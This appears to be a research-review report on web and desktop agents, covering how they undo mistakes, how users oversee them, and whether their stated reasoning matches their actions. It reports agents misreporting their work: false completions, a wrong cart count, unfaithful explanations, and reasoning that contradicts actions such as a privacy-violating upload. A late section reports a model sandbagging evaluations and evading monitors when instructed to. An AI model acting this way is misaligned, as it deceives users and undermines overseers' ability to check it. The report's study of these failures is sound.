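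The second check classified only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first as permanent. Dihan and colleagues accept these false alarms because the first check is fast. The second check can also be wrong, since some sites use POST for ordinary searches, and a badly designed ticket site could reserve a seat through a GET request.

When the second check finds a permanent change, WebOperator discards every earlier state and makes the current page the new root of its tree. This is sensible, because an old snapshot of the seat map is out of date once K7 and K8 are in the basket. But it also means the agent can't remove the seats by going back. It has to open the basket, remove them there and load a new seat map.

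### How often agents get back

BEAP-Agent, from Lu and colleagues, operates desktop software using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It uses depth-first search, which follows one route until it runs out of options and then returns to the nearest earlier state with something left to try. One model writes the plan and another carries it out. After every action, a "tracker" decides whether to continue, go back, give up or finish. When the agent goes back, the tracker also checks whether it reached the intended state. The system records the failed route so that the next plan can avoid it.

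On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, the agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks. These attempts took 2.72 steps on average, and the agent recovered in 65.5% of them. The success rate was above 80% in Chrome, possibly because changes between web pages are easier to see.

Returning to an earlier state often didn't lead to a finished task. BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of tasks with backtracking and 26.3% without it. That is a difference of about seven tasks, although roughly 130 triggered backtracking. The 65.5% figure also depends on the tracker's own judgement, and the tracker could mistake a similar-looking screen for a restored state.

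*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes TESSARA, a system that works on websites to write scripts software developers can use to test them. TESSARA links each step of a plan to its own piece of code, so it can tell which step failed. It first tries new plans from that point. If those keep failing, it goes back one step and plans again, provided the step looks reversible. Otherwise it discards the plan and starts a new one.

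TESSARA recovered in 857 of 1,118 attempts, or 76.7%. The success rate depended heavily on the action that it was backing out of.

| Type of action | Attempts | Recovered | Typical causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 94 | 90% | The layout changes |
| Following a link, tab or menu | 422 | 88% | Several links look alike |
| Filling in a form, before submission | 221 | 82% | The site saves changes automatically |
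| Opening a menu by hovering | 165 | 76% | The menu closes or overlaps another target |
| Combined or high-level steps | 114 | 52% | The agent misread the task |
| Submitting or confirming a form | 102 | 41% | The server has recorded the change |

TESSARA's rate is higher than BEAP-Agent's, but the two aren't comparable. BEAP-Agent's tracker checks whether the agent has returned to a valid state, while TESSARA counts an attempt as successful if the script can continue without a completely new plan. TESSARA could therefore count recovery from a form submission as successful even if the first submission is still on the server.

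Both systems go back by operating the site's interface, so they can undo only what the site allows. After a form submission, pressing Back may show the old form, but the server still has the data and may be set to receive the next page of a multi-page form. Cancelling is a new transaction, which the site may not allow or may offer only by phone.

On sites that save automatically, an agent can alter the user's account without submitting anything. If a ticket site saves a delivery address as the agent types it, clearing the box may delete the saved address instead of restoring the previous one.

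### The ReTrace test

If we judge recovery by whether the agent can continue or whether the screen looks right, we may miss hidden changes. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard in a test called ReTrace, which uses two desktop benchmarks, OSWorld on Linux and WindowsAgentArena on Windows. Only 13% and 21% of their tasks, respectively, involve the web, so the results apply only indirectly to browser agents.

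In ReTrace, an agent has restored an earlier state if it meets two conditions:

- Replaying the remaining actions from the original successful run completes the task.
- The screenshot is almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of at least 0.99.

The replay detects changes that the screen doesn't show. In the concert example, two seat maps may look the same even though the server is holding seats K7 and K8 in only one case. If the original run went on to buy two balcony seats, replaying those actions would produce the right order if no seats were held, but might produce four tickets if K7 and K8 were still held.

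Bang and colleagues built each test case from a task the agent had completed. They replayed its actions three times and kept the run only if it succeeded every time. They then chose a point partway through the run as the target and had the same model deliberately go wrong from there, by about one step in the short version and five in the long one. If the task then failed, they had an error state and a known point to return to.

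This procedure is not suited to environments that change unpredictably. In a live ticket sale, another customer might buy the balcony seats between two replays, and the agent could not restore the earlier state.

### Recovering with and without being asked

Bang and colleagues first put each agent in the error state and let it continue the task as usual. The table gives the share of OSWorld cases in which each agent restored the target state, averaged over three sets of cases.

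| Agent | Within 2 steps | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Agents evidently don't go back very often on their own, but ReTrace probably understates how often they correct themselves. The three best agents scored much lower with ten steps than with two, although more time should make an agent more likely to recover. Nobody had told them to stop at the target state, so an agent that undid its mistake at once and then went on with the task would have moved past the target by the tenth step. ReTrace would count that as a failure. It would also fail an agent that fixed the mistake without going back.

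The researchers then explicitly asked the agents to restore the earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it. Recovery rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks, though none of the agents recovered reliably. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. Bang and colleagues conclude that these agents have an ability to recover but don't use it in ordinary work. Part of the gain may also come from the clearer instruction, which specified exactly where to stop.

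### Going back partway or starting again

In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues tested how useful it would be for an agent to return to exactly the right place. They took 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and used another model to mark where each run first went wrong. The harness then returned the agent to one of four points: the start of the task, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, or a step chosen by a model. The agent had five tries from each point.

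All three ways of returning partway did better than starting again. The advantage was largest when the agent had only one or two tries and shrank with more tries. This makes sense because a restart gives the agent another chance to fail at steps it has already done correctly. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting from the home page to the right seat map and a 50% chance of finishing from there, a restart succeeds 45% of the time, while a return to the seat map succeeds 50% of the time. Over many attempts, both will probably succeed at least once.

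In this experiment, the harness handled backtracking by resetting the environment and replaying the saved actions. The results therefore show what an agent could gain from perfect recovery, which no current agent can achieve on a live website.

### Effects on the final result

Bang and colleagues also tested the whole process with the agents doing their own recovery. A detector checked for an error after each step. When it found one, another model call chose where to return, and the agent had ten steps to get there. The table gives the average success rate on OSWorld over two runs and the variation between them.

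| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 |

Two agents improved and two got worse. The ranges overlap in every row, so two runs aren't enough to be confident about any single agent. The pattern still fits the rest of the study, since the two that got worse also gained least when explicitly asked to recover.

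The best evidence for a benefit comes from another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers ran three times. The agent's success rate rose from 39.38% to 44.26% when the recovery prompt included the history only up to the target state, but to just 40.49% when the prompt also included the mistaken steps. The record of the mistake may have distracted the agent from where it was supposed to go.

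### How poor recovery makes matters worse

After each recovery attempt, the harness removed the later steps from the agent's history and told the agent that the environment had been restored. If the attempt had failed, the agent continued with false information about where it was.

Bang and colleagues describe two kinds of error that followed. In one, the agent acted on something that shouldn't have been on the screen. It needed to right-align the text on a slide, but the badly restored screen had the cursor on the alignment button, and the agent immediately clicked it without selecting the text first. In the other, the agent didn't notice that the screen was wrong. While changing a document's font, it tried to scroll through the list of fonts as if the list were still open, although a terminal window was covering it.

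On the ticket site, an agent might wrongly record the basket as empty when seats K7 and K8 were still in it. It would then add the two balcony seats and go to checkout with four tickets. If it had stayed at checkout the first time instead of going back, the worst outcome would probably have been an unfinished booking.

Whether an agent should try to go back therefore depends on how likely it is to get there. Let *r* be the chance that recovery works, *g* the resulting increase in the chance of finishing the task, and *h* the decrease if recovery fails. Going back is worthwhile when

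r × g > (1 − r) × h

The same recovery feature could help one agent and harm another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful recovery adds 30 percentage points and a failed one subtracts 10. An agent that recovers 60% of the time gains 14 points on average (18 − 4). One that recovers 10% of the time loses 6 (3 − 9), so it should continue from where it is or ask the user for help. Repeated attempts increase the effect. In ReTrace, more attempts helped Qwen3.5-9B and UI-TARS but often took EvoCUA-32B further off course.

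A harness could reduce the harm by checking the restored state before it rewrites the agent's history, as WebOperator does with its snapshots. If the check fails, the agent should at least keep an accurate record of what it has done.

### Does training on successful runs weaken recovery?

EvoCUA-32B completed more tasks than Qwen3.5-9B but was much worse at going back. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that move steadily towards a goal "may weaken" an agent's ability to recover. This is plausible, because successful runs contain few examples of making a mistake and undoing it, so a model trained only on them has little to learn recovery from.

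The evidence for this is limited. ReTrace compares different models, which vary in much more than their training on computer tasks, rather than one model before and after that training. It also drew each agent's test cases from that agent's own successful runs, so the agents had different tests. In the short OSWorld version, 38% of EvoCUA-32B's cases used presentation software and none used Chrome. For UI-TARS, the figures were 13% and 25%. If recovery is easier in a browser, as BEAP-Agent's results suggest, this difference would have favoured UI-TARS.

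The specialised agents also differed in how often they recovered from a short error when asked to. On OSWorld, UI-TARS succeeded in 27% to 32% of cases, depending on its settings, and EvoCUA-32B in 0% to 4%. EvoCUA-32B managed 14% to 20% on Windows, so its training evidently hadn't removed the ability altogether. Specialised training may instead have made it worse at following unfamiliar instructions, such as a request to undo its work, which would also produce low scores.

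A fair test would be to train one copy of a model only on successful runs and another on the same runs plus examples of mistakes and their correction, then give both the same recovery cases. Bang and colleagues propose adding such examples to training but haven't tried it.

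## What users can see while the agent works

Suppose the agent leaves seats K7 and K8 in the basket, adds two balcony seats and goes to checkout with four tickets. The user can stop the order only if the agent's display shows the extra seats and the user is looking at it.

### What each kind of display can show

Browser agents use six main kinds of display, often several at once. The table gives examples of what a user could see or miss with each one during the concert booking.

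| Display | What the user sees | Errors it can expose | Errors it can't expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the start | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent has taken $150 as the price per seat | A wrong click later on |
| Live view | The page as the agent works | Four tickets in the basket | Better seats that the agent never opened |
| Running account | A line of text for each action | A search on the wrong site | A line that doesn't match the page |
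| Alerts | A notice that the agent has finished or needs something | A stalled task | Any mistake the agent hasn't detected |
| Log afterwards | The recorded steps, often with screenshots | The step at which the error began | Options missing from the record |
| Final report | The result in a few sentences | A wrong date or price | A false completion |

A live view shows the seats the agent picked but not the ones it rejected. The user may see a pair for $148 and never learn that a better pair cost $120. *Atlas* (2026), which describes a research agent and not OpenAI's browser of the same name, offers one solution. Its log is a branching diagram of the options the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with a reason for each. Across the 28 runs in its user study, the agent put off an average of 22.2 options per run and ruled out 6.2.

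An agent's running account of its work can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an experimental browser agent from Microsoft. One participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's text listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it. Checking the live browser view, which showed only two, would have revealed the mistake.

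Alerts and final reports depend on the agent detecting its own mistakes, so if it wrongly marks a booking as complete, the user gets the same "finished" alert as for a successful one.

### What current products show

Project Mariner's dashboard had a live preview of the browser next to notes on the agent's progress. Chrome's auto browse is designed to need less watching. Jacobs reports that an animated icon marks the agent's tabs and that Chrome alerts the user when a task is complete or needs permission. Gemini Spark can keep working after the user closes the browser, according to TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI*.

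*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes ChatGPT Atlas as a browser with ChatGPT in a sidebar, and Claude for Chrome as an extension that works in the user's existing sessions. Both agents work in a browser the user already has open, unlike OpenAI's newer cloud browser.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have also differed in how much they explain. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier agents from both companies. Anthropic's agent included its reasons in the conversation log by default, while OpenAI's Operator mainly reported its actions, so the researchers had to ask for its reasons afterwards.

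Displays that rely on sight don't suit everyone. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) describes how one technology expert with low vision used Comet. He found it promising, but the study lists limited user control among Comet's problems. A Magentic-UI participant pointed out that written explanations could help people who use screen readers. Replacing a product's running written account with live video would therefore make it worse for them.

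### Reviewing a plan

In the largest of these user studies, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5 on six tasks, including a flight booking, a currency exchange and a trip to Japan. The assistant called simulated services instead of using a browser. Depending on their group, participants could edit the assistant's plan, check and correct each step during execution, do both, or do neither.

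Three of the six plans had flaws. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about 87% of the time on average.

Letting people edit the plans didn't help overall. Editing improved one flawed plan, which had combined two currency transactions into a single step, but on average it made all three of the plans that were already good worse. When the task was to set some alarms, the assistant succeeded 95% of the time if nobody intervened and 75% of the time if people edited the plan but didn't check the steps. Some of this decline may come from the study's requirement that every main step contain exactly one action.

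Checking the steps caught an error that wasn't in the plan. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 22% to 23% in the groups that checked each step and 3% to 6% in the others. Similarly, a plan for buying concert tickets can include "choose two seats together", but it can't specify which seats because the agent hasn't opened the seat map yet.

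Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when people weren't involved and 56% when they both edited the plan and checked the steps. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and people who did both reported a heavier mental load. The model is old, but that doesn't explain why people trusted bad plans and made good ones worse.

Users may find plans more useful for stating preferences than for catching mistakes. Seven of the twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study added their own preferences at the planning stage. Someone buying concert tickets could rule out resale sites at that stage.

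### Watching the agent work

Tang and colleagues tested live supervision on 16 imitation websites. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

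According to the paper's text, supervision improved results on 14 of the 16 tasks, but the table shows that with supervision people avoided the dark pattern more often on ten tasks, equally often on four and less often on two. On average, people avoided it 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised Operator.

Supervision doesn't account for all of that gain. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five tasks are a better test of what the person contributes. In them, people avoided the dark pattern 33% of the time when working alone and 54% of the time as supervisors, so supervision helped, but supervisors still fell for the dark pattern nearly half the time.

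Part of the improvement came from participants' caution. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then revisited the site and realised the bags might be too small.

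The display was tiring to follow because it put the agent's text beside the live page. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest putting short notes on the web page itself, which would at least give people one place to look, but they haven't tested this.

A user who watches the whole run spends as long on the task as the agent does. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports that the agent's successful runs on WebVoyager took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful ones 237 seconds, so a user would typically spend about twice as long watching a run that fails. One participant in the paper's user study said constant watching "defeats the whole purpose".

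The earlier rule for when to ask a question can be adapted to watching. Here *p* is again the chance of a mistake and *L* its cost, while *d* is the chance that a watching user catches it and *w* is the cost of their time. Watching is worthwhile when

p × d × L > w

In an invented example, a user values their time at $20 an hour, so four minutes of watching costs $1.33. If the agent makes a mistake on 10% of tasks and the user catches half of its mistakes, watching saves an average of $2 per task when a mistake costs $40, but only 5 cents when it costs $1. The user could do better by watching only the last minute before payment, which would cost 33 cents and still reveal the four tickets.

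### Checking the record afterwards

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two further studies in which people returned to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The tasks were web research questions and involved no purchases.

One of these studies compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the request's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They also took longest with the checklist, at nearly nine minutes per answer including time spent thinking aloud. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

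Half of the participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart for the concert might read "open ticket site, filter by price, choose seats", which looks fine even if the agent filtered for the wrong date.

For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original Magentic-UI display and four with the new one. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's published averages.

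| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

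The new display saved people some time, but they didn't catch any more errors with it. Their confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. They felt about equally sure of the correct and wrong answers they accepted, whereas with the original display they had felt surer of the correct ones.

The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so if the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the participant saw a tick. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers supervising coding agents sometimes took a similar shortcut, treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

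Twelve people are too few to rule out a benefit. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. But if people have to redo a task to check it, the agent hasn't saved them much work.

Software could do some of the checking instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for programs that read an agent's record, look for important choices the agent never showed the user, and point to the evidence for each one. For the concert, such a program might report that the agent excluded the balcony.

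### Background and parallel tasks

Many users would rather not watch the agent work. Eight of the twelve people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave it running while they did something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

When an agent works in the background, any safeguard that depends on the user seeing an error in time is weaker. Magentic-UI typically logs an event every five seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute misses about twelve events. A user who divides their attention evenly among five tasks has about a one in five chance of seeing an error that appears briefly in one of them.

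The Magentic-UI participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer.

The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The study had no comparison group doing one task at a time, so it doesn't show how many errors people missed because they were multitasking.

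Magentic-UI uses a red dot to mark tasks that need the user's input. Most participants found the dot clear, but it only signals that the agent has a question, so it would not alert users to a price the agent had estimated without telling them. Some participants caught up easily from the summaries when they returned to a task, but one said it was hard to go back after missing a key moment.

People may not notice when they start supervising an agent less closely. The 12 people interviewed about their everyday use of AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe times when this had happened, but they might not have recognised it at the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether the agent's choices are accurate and safe. When the agent works in the background, they are often doing unrelated work as well.

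A better dashboard can make people willing to supervise more agents. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of coding agents, the number of agents participants felt comfortable supervising rose from 4.19 to 5.69 out of a possible six. That figure measures comfort, not errors caught. If a dashboard leads people to run more agents but doesn't help them find more mistakes, more mistakes will get through.

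Product limits can allow more tasks than a user could realistically check. When auto browse launched, AI Ultra subscribers could run up to 200 tasks a day, according to Jacobs. At 221 seconds each, the time per answer in the study of the new display, reviewing 200 results would take more than twelve hours.

### Stopping the agent and taking over

A user who spots four tickets in the basket needs a way to stop the agent and correct the order. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension designed for this. Before each action, the agent highlights the part of the page it is about to use and explains why. If the user doesn't object within five seconds, it goes ahead. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and let it resume. CowPilot gives the model a record of the user's steps so that it doesn't repeat them.

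Ou and colleagues tested this on 27 tasks from WebArena's simulated websites.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Steps by the agent | Steps by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o and person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, a person who took over about one step per task nearly doubled the success rate. With the weaker Llama model, the person did almost half of the steps and still completed fewer tasks than someone working alone, so supervising a poor agent can be worse than not using one.

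These results are probably close to the best that takeover can achieve, because the testers were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well and had reason to watch closely. They usually stepped in when the agent was stuck or had clicked something obviously wrong, which are the easiest errors to see in a live view. The step counts also leave out the time spent watching.

CowPilot's five-second rule depends on the user being present. When an agent runs in a background tab, a lack of objection may mean only that the user is away.

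The agent can instead ask for help when it gets stuck. This works even if the user isn't watching, but only for errors the agent has detected. *Magentic-UI* reports a test on GAIA, a set of general research questions. A language model played the user and had background information on how to solve each task. The completion rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so some of the gain came from it doing the agent's work.

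Four of the twelve Magentic-UI participants wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, correct it and continue from there. This is difficult on a live website because the server keeps its changes when the agent goes back. Four also wanted an option besides yes and no when the agent asked for approval. With the four tickets, "Yes, but remove K7 and K8" would be more useful than a refusal that doesn't identify the problem.

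*Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm an agent's intermediate steps rather than only the end result, because one early mistake could force them to start again. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour reversible work, such as drafts and dry runs, where possible.

An agent working in the background can fill the shopping basket and stop before paying, so the user can check the order when they come back, provided the site holds the seats long enough. The user can then read the site's own list of seats and prices instead of several minutes of recorded clicks, and easily see that the basket holds four tickets.

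## Whether the stated reasoning can be trusted, and what users should be shown

The basket shows which seats the agent picked but not why, so the user has to rely on the agent's own explanation. That explanation may not match what caused the choice, and the user could then approve a purchase for reasons that didn't influence which seats the agent picked.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy good headphones. The site lists two similar pairs at the same price, and the agent buys the first pair only because it is listed first. The user might then read one of three accounts of the choice.

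The working text, which researchers call the chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts. It might read, "The first pair has clear sound and a comfortable fit, so I'll add it to the cart." The summary is the shorter version the product displays, such as "Compared two pairs and chose the better one." A later explanation is what the agent writes when the user asks why it bought that pair, perhaps "I chose it for its build quality."

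List order can influence the model's choice without appearing in its working text. The summary can leave out something that the working text included. The model writes a later explanation from the record of the run, so it can give a reason that fits the choice but played no part in it.

A researcher can find the real cause by swapping the order of the two pairs and running the agent again. If the agent now buys the other pair and praises its build quality, the order determined the choice. A shopper normally sees only one run, so they can't tell what caused the choice.

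### Shopping agents and the cues on a page

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 17 models in a simulated online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to the cart, writing out its reasoning before every action.

When ratings and prices were equal, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it viewed first about 96% of the time, 92.7 percentage points more often than the one it viewed second. Most of the other models chose the second product more often, GPT-4o Mini by 50.5 points. GPT-5 did so by 5.1 points, which could be chance. Because the favored position depends on the model, users can't correct for it with a rule of thumb.

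Cherep and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the agents' reasoning and notes and record whether they mentioned the price, the rating, a persuasive message the researchers had added to the page (such as "This product is a best seller!") or anything else. The mentions broadly matched the factors that had swayed the agents' choices, which is some evidence that the reasoning and notes can be trusted. But position had no category of its own, so the analysis couldn't show whether GPT-4.1 Nano ever mentioned it, even though it was the main influence on that model's choices. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and put more trust in the choices themselves.

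*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) comes closest to the headphones example. One of its prompts instructed shopping agents to ignore a product's position and to state which specific factors made their chosen product superior. Position still affected their choices, though how much varied by model. An agent could therefore list the merits of a product it had chosen partly for its place on the page.

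In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) report that models chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. A model that ignored position would have chosen the first product half the time, so the result is consistent with position alone determining about one choice in eight.

They also measured how much sellers' claims mattered by raising the price of the product with the claim until models chose it only half the time. For six of the claims and framings tested, models chose the product with the claim or framing at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset this preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a model would be as likely to recommend $121 headphones with the claim as matching $100 headphones without it. The models answered only "Left" or "Right", so the study shows how much more a shopper could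 pay because of an incomplete explanation, but not how often explanations are incomplete.

More reasoning doesn't reliably protect an agent from nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 browser agents to a replica grocery shop to choose one of two products in each of six categories. They varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the promotion would pick the promoted product about 50% of the time.

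| What the page did | Chose the promoted product, reasoning off | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected one product | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Following the satisfaction label is defensible when the user has stated no preference. Agents also usually left preselected boxes unchanged, although preselection is no evidence of quality. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) analysed 427 runs and found that discount banners often overrode the agents' deliberation and made them explore less. On a ticket site, an agent might stop searching at the seats under a "20% off" banner and never open the listing for a cheaper pair.

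### How often the text mentions what changed the answer

These shopping tests measure agents' choices well, but they don't show how often agents acknowledge a cue. Question-answering tests give better evidence on that.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one scenario, the model gives its view on a county vote about resettling refugees, and the prompt also contains evidence of the user's politics. This evidence, which might be a short profile, emails or browsing history, arrives either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, roughly the way a harness passes a web page to an agent.

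The researchers looked at answers that took the user's side and checked whether the working text stated a decision to tailor the answer. Let *F* be the share of all answers that follow the cue, and *S* the share of those whose working text states the decision. Then

share that follow the cue silently = F × (1 − S)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, 20% of all answers follow it silently.

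All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Silent following was 3 to 21 points more common for cues from a tool than for the same text in the user's message. Models were also less open about cues they had to infer, such as a political leaning implied by browsing history, than about cues in a plain summary.

Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, but this didn't solve the problem. The gap between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so.

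The rates don't carry over to shopping, because the study used opinion questions and a single tool call that the researchers had written in advance. The direction of the finding probably still holds. Browser agents get most of their information from pages, and the models disclosed least when information reached them that way.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared models' working text with the answer a user would see. The study gave twelve open-weight models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The table covers the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer.

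| Where words about the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the working text mentioned the hint, the visible answer left it out 63% of the time. This varied widely between models. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the working text but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases. Models were most open about following a hint when it came from the professor.

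Young detected mentions of the hint by searching for keywords such as "expert", "source" and "pattern". A long working text can contain these words by chance, so the figure of 88% for working texts that seem to mention the hint may be too high. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows that the method matters, since two ways of classifying the same study's results gave 69.7% and 82.6% as the share of faithful reasoning. The visible answers in Young's test also aren't product summaries, though a summary can omit an influence in the same way.

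### When the action doesn't match the text

An agent's actions can also differ from its stated reasoning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues studied this in phone agents in *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025). At each step, a separate evaluator worked out which action the agent's reasoning implied, and the researchers compared that action with the correct one and with the one the agent took. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong action was more common than the reverse, and it remained common in the largest models. In the concert example, the agent might write "select C4 and C5" but click C6.

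The test may overstate the problem, because the evaluator could see the screenshot and may have inferred the right action from it even when the agent's reasoning was vague. The evaluator model was also one of the agents under test.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a more worrying mismatch in a desktop agent running GPT-4.1. The agent correctly noted that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would violate privacy, then began the upload. A user who read only the reasoning would have thought the files were safe.

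However, the reasoning an agent writes can affect what it does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small Qwen models file-handling tasks in which some files were locked. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text that contradicted the task record, its next command tended to follow the replacement text. Without any reasoning, one of the models often relied on an outdated lock status. A shopping agent may similarly need to write out its sums to track how much of $150 remains after fees.

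These findings are compatible with the shopping tests. If the order of the list makes the model describe the first pair of headphones more favorably, that description may well cause the purchase. The text then influences the decision but omits that the preference came from the list order.

### OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra

Developers read working text to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that this has become harder. Astra has more control over its working text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

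OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor and is much less likely to make unauthorised transactions in browsing tests. Both claims can be true, since an agent can make fewer mistakes while its working text becomes a less reliable guide to those that remain. The company says it wants to preserve this kind of monitoring but also needs ways to audit models without relying on their working text.

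Astra's system card, quoted by Gizmodo, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its working text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more concerned about the precedent. They objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its computation without writing it out, because other companies might take the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

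None of this measures how well Astra explains a purchase, but a shopping product that relies on working text to justify its choices may have to change when the developer changes the model.

### Three positions on what to show

One position is that users should see the full working text. Young's results show that it contains more than the visible answer, and a user in a dispute might find where the agent misread the budget. D'Oro and colleagues argue that agents should expose their inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions at a level of detail that helps people oversee them, but don't specify how much text that means.

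The practical objection to showing users all of an agent's reasoning is its length. If an agent writes 150 words at each of 64 actions, the user has 9,600 words to read, which takes about 40 minutes, long enough for most people to book the tickets themselves. The text may also repeat private details from the user's email, which anyone else who can open the log could read. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold the reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models.

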